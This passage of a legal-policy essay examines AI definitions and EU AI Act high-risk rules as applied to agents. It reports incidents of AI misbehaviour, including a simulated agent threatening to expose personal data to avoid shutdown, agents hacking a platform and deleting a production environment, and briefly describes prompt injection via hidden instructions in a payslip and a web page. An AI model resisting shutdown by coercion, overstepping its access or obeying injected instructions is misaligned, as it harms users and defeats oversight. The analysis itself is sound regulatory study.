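There is a good argument against that reading. The European Commission justifies the exclusion by saying that such systems only do basic data processing, which it defines as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, but fitting a regression involves both. On the other hand, the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a method belongs outside the definition, and lenders have used regression for decades. The answer matters because the AI Act treats the assessment of creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A bank with an old regression formula might escape duties that apply to a rival with a neural network, even if the two reject the same people. A supplier that advertises regression as AI could also reasonably argue to an EU regulator that it is not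 AI.

The face matcher clearly qualifies as an AI system because it learned from labelled faces. The act also defines "biometric identification", which involves comparing a person's biometric data with data stored in a database. In the earlier example, Gemini guessed who was in an obscured photograph. Gemini is an AI system, but it probably was not performing biometric identification because it had no gallery of faces to search. A court could disagree if it regarded the faces in the training data as a kind of database.

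A chatbot also meets the definition, because its model learned from data and it generates content. However, the act defines the general-purpose model inside it separately, and the guidelines expressly do not address the boundary between model and system. Other texts are of limited help in drawing that boundary. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

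An agent also meets every element of the definition, so it falls in the same category as the spam filter. The definition does not depend on which tools an agent has, how long it runs or whether it can spend money.

### Whether a broad definition does any harm

Defenders of a broad definition can reply that it only determines which systems a law might cover, and that the duties depend on what people use a system for. The guidelines support this reply, since the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the act. Nicholas Garcia, an editor of the Aspen handbook, writes in its closing chapter that companion terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision" often do more than the definition of AI to determine how a law applies.

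Wang and colleagues think that failing to separate the two kinds of AI causes confusion, and cite two US state bills as evidence. The first is the New York State Assembly's A6453-B, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Its definition of AI, taken from the federal one of 2020, covers predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content. Wang and colleagues contrast this definition with provisions on the theft of model weights, which they consider clearly aimed at generative systems. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

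The full text gives them less support than this contrast suggests. The bill's definition of AI is only the broadest of several nested definitions. Its duties fall on large developers of "frontier models", which it identifies mainly by a compute threshold and a training cost above $100 million. Ordinary face-matching and credit-scoring systems fall far below both thresholds.

Theft is also a small part of the bill. It is one of several "safety incidents" that a developer must report within 72 hours, and it counts only if it gives evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Another reportable incident is a model acting autonomously in ways its user did not request, which describes an agent's failure far better than anything in the bill's definition of AI. Developers must also publish a safety protocol and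 may not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She objected to the duties, not to the definition of AI. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law on frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In New York, then, the defenders are right that the broad definition did little harm, although the terms that narrowed the bill concerned computation and cost rather than use.

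New Mexico's House Bill 60 is a better example for Wang and colleagues. A committee's version of the bill, the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), uses the revised OECD wording, limited to machine learning. It also includes any system that its developer markets as AI, so it would have covered regression software relabelled and sold as AI. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, defined as those that make or substantially influence a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home.

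The developer of such a system has to tell its customers who owned the training data and which "factors in the data" the system uses to produce its outputs. It also has to give the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender or racial group in every data set. A bank that trained a loan model on 50,000 past applications could list the factors, which are columns such as income and debt, and could count the applicants in each group if it recorded their characteristics. The developer of a language model has no such columns to list, and most of the documents in its training data do not record anyone's age or ethnicity.

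The committee seems to have seen part of the problem, because it exempted technology that communicates with consumers only in ordinary language, to inform them or answer questions, and takes no autonomous action without their intervention. The legislative analyst Bedeaux (2025) concluded in *Bill Analysis* that the exemption appeared to exclude systems such as ChatGPT, which the original bill might have covered when people used them for consequential decisions.

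The exemption is narrow. Ranking CVs for an employer is not answering consumers' questions, so the developer of a language model used that way might still owe the disclosures. The bill protects trade secrets but has no general exception for information that nobody possesses. An agent would lose the exemption as soon as it acted on its own, which is an unusually clear legal distinction between chatbots and agents. But the bill mainly addresses discrimination in consequential decisions, and it would do little about an agent that sent a customer's money to the wrong account.

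House Bill 60 never became law. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) page, the committee recommended its new version of the bill on February 25, 2025, and the bill was postponed indefinitely the same day.

The bill shows a limit of the defence of broad definitions, because tying duties to use settled which systems were covered but didn't ensure that their developers could comply. A narrower definition would have been a poor remedy. If the bill had left out language models, an employer could have avoided its rules by replacing a classifier with a chatbot. Changing the list of disclosures would have been better, for instance to include how well the system ranks applicants in tests. The fault lay in a duty written for systems with a fixed set of inputs, so the bill supports the argument's third premise more than it supports a complaint about definitions.

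### How twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI

Some governments define general-purpose AI separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals from the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The study leaves out the United States and China because it includes only jurisdictions that don't host a developer of frontier models. Only 42 of the documents define general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI, and they contain 52 definitions in total.

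The team checked each definition for six features, such as large scale, training on unlabelled data and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Training on unlabelled data was the most common, appearing in 22 definitions. Just over two thirds did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which makes a model general, and many listed kinds of content instead. Eighteen included none of the six features because they defined generative AI only by what it produces.

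A definition based on content can set an odd boundary. It covers a program that can only draw logos, but may not clearly cover an agent that uses a language model to move files or money without ever showing anyone text.

Only five of the 20 binding instruments on general-purpose AI defined it, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. This makes the definitions' odd boundaries less serious, since guidance for office staff on using chatbots can reasonably describe them by their output.

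These figures do not show how common broad definitions like the EU's are, because Schwab and colleagues excluded definitions of AI in general. They chose the jurisdictions for variety and warn against generalising from them. Only the EU's definitions covered all six features, but the researchers derived those features partly from the AI Act.

### Definitions and the courts

In the United States, the wording of a federal definition has mattered more since 2024. Under the Chevron doctrine, courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright. In his introduction to Adams and colleagues' handbook, Garcia argues that legislators must therefore get definitions right in the statute, since they can no longer leave the job to agencies. If Congress adopted the EU's wording and an agency announced that regression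 was not AI, a judge could decide otherwise.

Garcia overstates the change. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The ruling also concerns federal agencies, whereas the bills in New York and New Mexico were state legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority. The American position is also not so different from the European one, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts either.

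A precise definition may also become outdated, as the OECD's 2019 list of outputs did. In the handbook's last chapter, Garcia suggests that legislators should sometimes leave AI undefined and write rules about the harm instead. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 federal bill, came close to this by covering automated decision systems regardless of technique. According to the handbook's timeline, its definition needed no update after ChatGPT. But a definition based on decisions about people would not cover a model that helps somebody build a weapon, which is one of the harms New York wrote its bill to address.

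## Intended purpose and the EU list of high-risk uses

The EU's definition of an AI system covers both spam filters and agents, but the AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on AI systems for those classed as "high-risk". A system usually becomes high-risk because of its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. The provider is whoever develops the system or puts it on the market. The list of high-risk purposes is also a good test of the second premise, that the drafters had the harms of narrow systems in mind.

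### The uses that worried the drafters

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) appeared in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. Its high-risk uses included recognising people at a distance, sorting job applications, grading exams, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who receives public benefits and predicting who will reoffend. Nearly all of these uses involve software that identifies, scores or ranks people. According to the recitals, they are high-risk because errors in biometric identification can discriminate by age, ethnicity or sex, recruitment software can repeat past discrimination against women or disabled people, and a person who wrongly loses a benefit may lose their livelihood.

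The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, describes AI as an "emerging general-purpose technology". Economists use this phrase for any technology with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity, so it does not imply a forecast of general-purpose models. A footnote adds that most AI systems at the time were rule-based. The assessment also repeats an OECD passage that uses "intelligent agent" as another name for an AI system, which consists of sensors, a program and some means of acting on the world. The term therefore covers a car park barrier that reads number plates.

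Some parts of the proposal fit the premise less well. The proposal already listed "content" among the outputs of an AI system. It also required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine, and users of deepfakes to disclose that the images or recordings are artificial. The drafters therefore knew about software that generates text and pictures, but they mostly treated it as a matter for disclosure. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, when they amended the text, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

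The European Commission still justifies the law with examples of narrow systems. Its *AI Act* page cites an unfair hiring decision and an application for a public benefit. The page also lists a ban, added in 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers evidently responded to generative AI here by adding to the existing list of prohibitions.

### A fraud-scoring system in the Dutch courts

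The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) is a well-documented example of the harms under discussion while the Commission prepared its proposal. It was separate from the child benefit scandal. Municipalities and agencies such as the tax authority could ask the social affairs ministry to run SyRI on a neighbourhood, and they supplied records on residents' work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. A government bureau replaced the names with codes, linked the records and compared them with a risk model. If the model flagged somebody, officials restored the name, analysed the case further and could report that person as worth investigating for fraud, without having to tell them.

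Civil rights groups sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. Neither the court nor the people flagged could therefore check how the system reached its results. The court also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, which risked reinforcing prejudice against poorer residents and immigrants.

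SyRI had one fixed purpose, and the 2021 proposal listed the closely related purpose of helping authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The system was still hard to assess, because no outsider could measure its error rate, although the rate was measurable in principle. The state also denied that SyRI used self-learning software. If officials wrote all its rules by hand, the AI Act's definition of AI might exclude it, even if its purpose matched one on the list.

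### Product-safety law as a rival explanation

The act's reliance on a fixed purpose may come more from European product law than from narrow AI. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), the law professors Kaminski and Selbst describe the act's core as an extension of the EU's product-safety regime. Under that regime, a manufacturer states what a product is for, deals with the hazards of that use and shows that the product meets legal requirements, often by following technical standards. Public authorities can then inspect products on the market.

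The term "intended purpose" comes from that tradition. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines it as the use given in the manufacturer's label, instructions and sales material, and the AI Act's definition is very similar. The EU also had a constitutional reason to regulate AI as a product. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and that the act rests on its power over the internal market. The drafters might well have built the law around intended purpose even if they had been thinking mainly of chatbots.

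However, product law does not explain what is on the list, since nothing in the regulation of toys or lifts would lead a legislator to single out CV sorting and credit scoring. Kaminski and Selbst themselves describe the core of the act as aimed at "predictive AI systems" and the provisions on general-purpose models as a later departure from it. This supports the second premise, though it isn't independent of Wang and colleagues' similar view, because Selbst co-wrote both papers. Most plausibly, legislators took the form from product law but based the list on the harms of narrow systems.

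The impact assessment compared a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, a general law for high-risk uses and a general law for all AI. The Commission chose the general law for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else. It therefore grouped many technologies under one law but rejected the option of treating them all alike.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the trouble comes from grouping all AI together, lawmakers could create a separate category for agents. But if it comes from product law, a new category that still required an intended purpose would have the same weakness. Product law also suits some narrow systems badly. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the act gives individuals no right of redress, although protecting their fundamental rights is one of its stated aims. The groups that challenged SyRI won in court with a privacy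 argument, which is different from asking an inspector whether a product conforms to its documentation.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the act sets out two routes to high-risk status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain both.

The product route applies to an AI system that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It applies only if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that helps guide a surgical robot could qualify, but an office chatbot would not, even if a hospital used it to write letters.

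The other route runs through Annex III, which names eight areas and certain uses within each. Most disputes about general-purpose systems concern this route.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating in tests |
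| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of workers |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending |
| Migration | Risk assessment of travellers, asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assistance to judges, influencing elections |

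A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if the list includes its specific use. For example, the list includes systems that predict whether a particular person will become a victim of crime. It does not cover systems that predict crime at a particular location, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out. The eight areas are the same as in 2021, although legislators added some uses, including insurance pricing and attempts to influence elections. A language model could do many of the listed jobs, but no entry covers an agent that deletes a company's files or sends its money to the wrong account while doing ordinary office work.

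Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed purpose but does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
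- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who will decide a claim.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it for evading the rules. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work.

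These conditions favour software with a narrow task. A program that checks whether a candidate is on the bar association's register gives a yes or no and can qualify. A general-purpose assistant can make the same check, but it can also comment on the candidate's career, so its provider would find it much harder to show that the task is narrow.

### An office assistant that ranks applicants

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for "any task in your office". Its website mentions emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes, but not recruitment. A customer gives it 200 applications for a job and asks for the ten best. The assistant is clearly an AI system and not a safety component. Ranking applicants is a listed use under "employment". Whether the assistant is high-risk therefore depends on whether ranking applicants is part of its intended purpose.

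The act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. A provider could argue that it specified no use in recruitment. The European Commission takes a stricter view in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. This applies especially when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ranking CVs is both, since language models can already do it and employers have an obvious reason to use them for it.

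The assistant would therefore count as high-risk, and the exemption would not apply. Ranking people by their suitability for a job evaluates each person, so it is both profiling and more than a preparatory task. The supplier would have to make this assessment before putting the product on the market, because under the draft a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it for the listed purpose.

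If the supplier's terms of service forbid use in recruitment but its promotional video still shows a manager sorting CVs, the ban would not be enough under the draft, because the marketing promotes the forbidden use. The supplier would have to state the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials. If it did so and the customer ranked applicants anyway, the supplier could probably avoid high-risk status. Under Article 25, the customer might then count as the provider because it had changed the system's purpose. It would take on the provider's duties, even though it may know nothing about how the assistant works.

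A system's classification does not change because a human recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and that human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. A person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. In one of the guidelines' examples, users may override a tool's rankings, but the tool is still high-risk because recruiters rely mainly on those rankings.

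The supplier might also divide the work among several agents, with separate agents to collect CVs, extract qualifications, score them and book interviews. The Commission would treat the agents as a single system if their linked actions together served a high-risk purpose. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks this stops attempts to avoid the rules by splitting up a system.

The interview-booking agent's status is less certain. The Commission lists scheduling, on its own, as an example of an exempt task. One paragraph of the draft removes the exemption from components of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", but another preserves it for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not affect the decision. A scheduler that only receives a list of names after the ranking is finished might therefore be exempt under the second paragraph but not the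 first.

Whether a use is high-risk also depends on who uses the software. If an applicant asks an assistant to compare their CV with a job advertisement and suggest improvements, the Commission does not count that as recruitment, because the applicant controls the tool and the employer never sees its advice. An employer screening CVs against a job description uses software for a very similar technical task. In this case, a rule based on purpose draws a sensible distinction that a rule based on the technology would miss.

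### Doubts about the draft

The Commission's treatment of broadly marketed systems could bring most chatbots into the high-risk category. A supplier that excluded no uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements for recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading and every other listed use its product could perform. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggests that the Commission's text may set a high bar. Suppliers will probably respond by listing many exclusions, which could shift responsibility to customers without changing what the software can do.

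The passage could also be challenged in court. The act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately from intended purpose, and the draft places such misuse outside that purpose. Yet the draft also uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose includes. A court might object that a provider cannot have specified a use it never mentioned. The Commission's best answer is that a company advertising a product for "any task" has specified every task. This is convincing for the assistant in the example but less so for a product sold only as a writing aid, even if both run on the same model.

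These classification guidelines are still a draft. They were due by 2 February 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). The Commission opened a consultation on them in May 2026 and extended the deadline for responses from 23 June to 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a round-up dated 24 November, does not report their adoption. Like the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the final version will not be binding.

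### Faroldi's objection

Faroldi, who directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia, argues in the policy brief *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026) that agents cannot fit this framework at all. He says that a product-style risk assessment needs three things, and that a sufficiently general agent lacks all three.

A general agent lacks a stable purpose that a risk assessor could use. People value such an agent because it does whatever they ask, so a purpose such as "helping users" is accurate but too vague to show which risks to look for. A narrower purpose would give the assessor something to test but would misdescribe the product.

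The assessment also requires a limited set of foreseeable misuses. A coffee machine can fail or be misused in only a few ways, and its maker can list them. An agent combines actions into sequences that its developer never considered, and it may discover new ones itself. A sequence can be harmful even when each step looks harmless.

Finally, the assessor must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. An agent can change both while it works, because it sends emails, edits files and starts transactions that alter the situation it faces next. Faroldi considers these failures conceptual and thinks better data or more careful testing would not fix them.

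He does think risk assessment can work for agents in restricted settings, such as a coding agent confined to a test environment. He suggests two measures. One is the expected gap between the agent's performance and that of an ideal agent in the same setting, which requires the assessor to know what the ideal agent would do. The other is the sum of the probabilities that the agent will break particular rules. Suppose an agent books business trips, and in tests it exceeds the budget on 1% of trips and sends passport details to the wrong recipient on 0.1%. The expected number of violations is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 per trip, or 11 in every 1,000 trips. A regulator could limit that number without listing every way a booking might go wrong.

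For general agents, Faroldi proposes regulation closer to the way law governs people. Legislators address rules to people who can understand them and hold those people responsible for breaking them, without assigning them an intended purpose or listing their foreseeable misuses. He wants developers to build agents that treat legal rules as reasons for action instead of disadvantages to weigh against a goal. This proposal is the weakest part of the brief, because it depends on agents that respond reliably to such reasons, and he acknowledges that building them is technically demanding.

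### How far the draft answers him

The draft guidelines partly answer the objection about purpose. Faroldi is right that "any task" is a poor basis for identifying risks, but under the draft it is a sufficient basis for classification. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by being vague about purpose or by dividing one agent into several. Anyone who claims that general-purpose agents fall outside the EU's list because they have no fixed purpose now has to explain why the Commission's reading is wrong.

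But classification only determines which duties apply. Once the provider of the office assistant learned that its product was high-risk for recruitment, it could test how the assistant ranks applicants, and it could do the same for credit scoring and exams. That would be expensive, but the list of high-risk uses is finite, so Faroldi exaggerates when he treats an open-ended range of behaviour as an obstacle to any useful assessment. An employer cannot foresee everything a new cashier might do, but can still estimate the risk of theft and limit the cashier's access to the safe.

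His objection is much stronger for harms outside the list. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Uuk's newsletter, rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that similar incidents were likely. Hacking a company is not one of the purposes in Annex III, and no provider would advertise it as one. A system sold for "any task" could be high-risk because it might rank job applicants, even if the harm it caused had nothing to do with applicants. The Commission is pursuing such incidents with the models' developers under the act's separate chapter on general-purpose models.

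The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses to it without a new law, but Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas, which were chosen in 2021. The Commission could probably add another use in employment or education. Adding agents that control bank accounts or computer networks would often require new legislation.

Faroldi first recommends that the Commission's AI Office fund an independent study of whether providers of agents already on the market can carry out the required risk assessments. There would be little need for such a study if the failures were purely conceptual. The study would probably show a range, with a travel-booking agent near one end and an agent with full control of a computer near the other.

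### The delay and its official reasons

The duties attached to high-risk status do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. In May 2026, the Council and the Parliament postponed both by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

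According to the European Parliament's research service, the official reasons for the amendments are missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

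These reasons barely support the argument that the act is late because it fits agents badly. The makers of face matchers and credit-scoring systems also have no standards to follow, and a government that hasn't appointed an inspector cannot inspect any kind of AI. The delay also leaves existing narrow systems outside the rules for longer.

The transitional rules may favour narrow classifiers over systems built on general-purpose models. High-risk systems that reach the market before a cut-off date come under the act only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could keep the same credit-scoring formula for years and stay exempt. Suppliers of assistants built on language models would find that harder, because they may replace the model or add new tools several times a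 year, and any of those changes could count as significant.

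## EU duties on accuracy, oversight and responsibility applied to agents

The high-risk duties due to start in December 2027 include no special rules for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of the European Commission's help service for companies, states that the act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". A high-risk agent must therefore meet the same requirements as a program that scores loan applicants. The page adds that the Commission's thinking on agents is "only preliminary".

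In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree that the act covers most agents but say its duties suit them badly. They argue that the act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility among clearly defined parties. This view is close to the third premise of the argument, and the best way to test it is to apply the duties to one agent.

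### A housing office with two options

One of their examples is an agent that allocates limited housing aid. Suppose a city has 300 rent subsidies and 2,000 applicants. It could buy a narrow system trained on past cases to estimate how likely each applicant is to lose their home within six months, and leave the rest to officials. Or it could buy an agent that a software company built on another firm's language model.

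| Step | With the scoring program | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check records | Officials enter income, rent and household size | The agent searches tax and rent records and asks applicants for missing papers |
| Rank applicants | The program gives each applicant a score, and officials choose | The agent weighs need, fairness and council priorities, and picks 300 names |
| Write to applicants | Officials write the letters | The agent writes and sends them |
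| Update files | Officials record each decision | The agent changes the files, which triggers payment |

Either product would be high-risk, because the act's list includes systems that help authorities decide who receives public benefits.

### The shop-running trials

Gardhouse and colleagues take their main evidence of uneven performance from trials in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Anthropic published the first results on 27 June 2025. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers of specialty drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it had lost money by the end of the month. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer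 program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

On 18 December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. Four days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the same system had done badly at the newspaper's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at more than $1,000, though the newspaper's headline mentions only hundreds.

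These were demonstrations at two workplaces with models that are now a year or more old, so the losses are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The difference between the two offices matters more, because good results in one did not carry over to the other, where people treated the agent differently, and a provider has to test its product before it knows who the customers will be. People applying for housing would also have a much stronger reason to manipulate an agent than employees who want a cheap drink.

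### Accuracy and consistency

Article 15 of the act requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. The maker of the scoring program can compare the program's predictions with what happened to past applicants whose cases were kept out of training. Aid complicates the comparison, since some of those applicants kept their homes because they received it.

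Much of the agent's work also has right answers, such as whether an applicant earned €1,400 last month or which deadline a letter should give. The duty is easy to apply to these tasks, but errors accumulate over a series of steps. Suppose the agent takes five steps per application and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 0.98^5, or about 90%, chance of completing an application without error, and it would make at least one error on around 190 of the 2,000 applications. A provider that declared only the 98% would mislead its customers, so the declared figure should cover whole applications.

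The ranking's accuracy is harder to assess. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy presupposes a standard for correct answers, and that no such standard exists for an agent balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. But the scoring program has the same problem, less visibly. Its developers replaced the question of who should receive aid with the question of who is likely to lose their home, which has a measurable answer, but choosing that target was still a value judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves cite a legal commentary by Braun Binder and Egli that makes a similar criticism of AI systems in general.

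The city could give the agent a measurable target too, by adopting a points scheme and telling the agent to apply it. The scheme might give 40 points for an eviction notice and 20 for a child under five, and an auditor could check the ranking against it. The accuracy requirement fails only if the city tells the agent to "allocate the aid fairly" and lets it choose the criteria, which would be a questionable way to distribute public money regardless of the AI Act.

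The act does not define consistency. Testers usually measure how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, so, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the requirement has the same weaknesses as those measures. It would help to read the term more broadly and also test whether the agent repeats its own decisions. The provider could run the same 2,000 applications through the agent ten times and count how many of the 300 places go to different people. This test does not require knowing the right decisions, and a public office that treats identical files differently has a problem in any case. The test would be trivial for a scoring program with fixed weights, which normally gives the same file the same score every time. High agreement would not prove that the agent chose well, because it could repeat the same mistake.

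Neither product has to reach a particular accuracy score. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the technical standard on accuracy sets out metrics and methods but no minimum, so each provider has to decide what level is "appropriate" and justify it.

### Robustness and manipulation

Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness is the Article 15 requirement that suits agents best, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. The article covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, including those caused by interacting with people and other systems. If the income register goes offline, the scoring program should refuse to produce a score, and the agent should stop ranking people.

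The article's examples of safeguards are backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, it concentrates on biased outputs that influence later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this leaves out agents that pursue a goal by unintended means. They describe a simulation, which Anthropic published in June 2025, where an agent read in company emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A housing agent instructed to clear a backlog might close the file of everyone who replies a day late. A backup server would not prevent either behaviour. The article's wording is broad enough for a technical standard to require tests for such behaviour, but someone would still have to write that standard.

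An applicant might also upload a payslip with a hidden sentence telling the agent to treat the case as urgent, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Hidden instructions on a web page led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal login details. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) complain in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 15 lists older, more familiar attacks. Yet the list includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes the payslip quite well. The legal duty therefore applies to agents in this case, but a reliable defence is difficult to find.

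Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for companies, recommend placing the defence outside the model. They do not regard a written instruction such as "do not delete files" as a security control, because the model may fail to follow it. Instead, the software that connects the model to other programs should lack a delete function. An agent that summarises emails, for instance, needs permission to read them but not to send or delete them. The housing agent could likewise have access only to the tax records of current applicants. The scoring program needs few such limits because it can only return a number.

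### Risks that design can reduce

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. Gardhouse and colleagues think this suits agents better than Article 15 does, because many agent failures appear only after deployment. But Article 9 covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. They conclude that it probably does not adequately address harm from behaviour and interactions the provider did not foresee.

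A design can contain harm whose cause nobody predicted, which makes the limit less serious than it looks. A cap of 20 file changes an hour would restrict the damage the housing agent could do before someone notices, whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a faulty database or a strange interpretation of its goal.

A design limit is less useful when several organisations' systems cause the harm together. For example, applicants might use their own agents to rewrite and resubmit claims until the city's agent accepts them. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren, a policy fellow at the research institute Mila who works for Microsoft, observes that a provider cannot test its agent with every other agent it might interact with, but can no longer easily call such interactions unforeseeable. Nugteren suggests testing how an agent behaves when it receives conflicting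 instructions or deals with systems that pursue other goals.

Nugteren supports the concern with an experiment on two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. They produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when working together and in less than 3% when working separately. Judging by its title, the original study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, examined deliberate misuse, so it is weak evidence about agents that interact by chance.

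Narrow systems can also interact badly. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations whose adaptive pricing programs learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. Each program had one task and might have passed a test on its own. The third premise therefore overstates how stably narrow systems behave after testing, and for some of them that stability depends on how people use them.

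### Human oversight

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They should also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

With the scoring program, an official reads a score, looks at the file and ignores the score if it seems wrong, before anything has happened to the applicant. By the time the official stops the agent, it may have sent 400 letters. The office can restore its files from a backup, but it cannot help a family that gave up a temporary flat because a letter promised them a subsidy. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention a similar problem in software, where Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025,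 which led to a 13-hour regional outage.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is hard to achieve with agents. An automatic shutdown needs a list of events that should trigger it, and nobody can list every event in advance. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. They add that a model's explanation of its reasoning may not reflect what shaped its behaviour, which makes the output harder to interpret.

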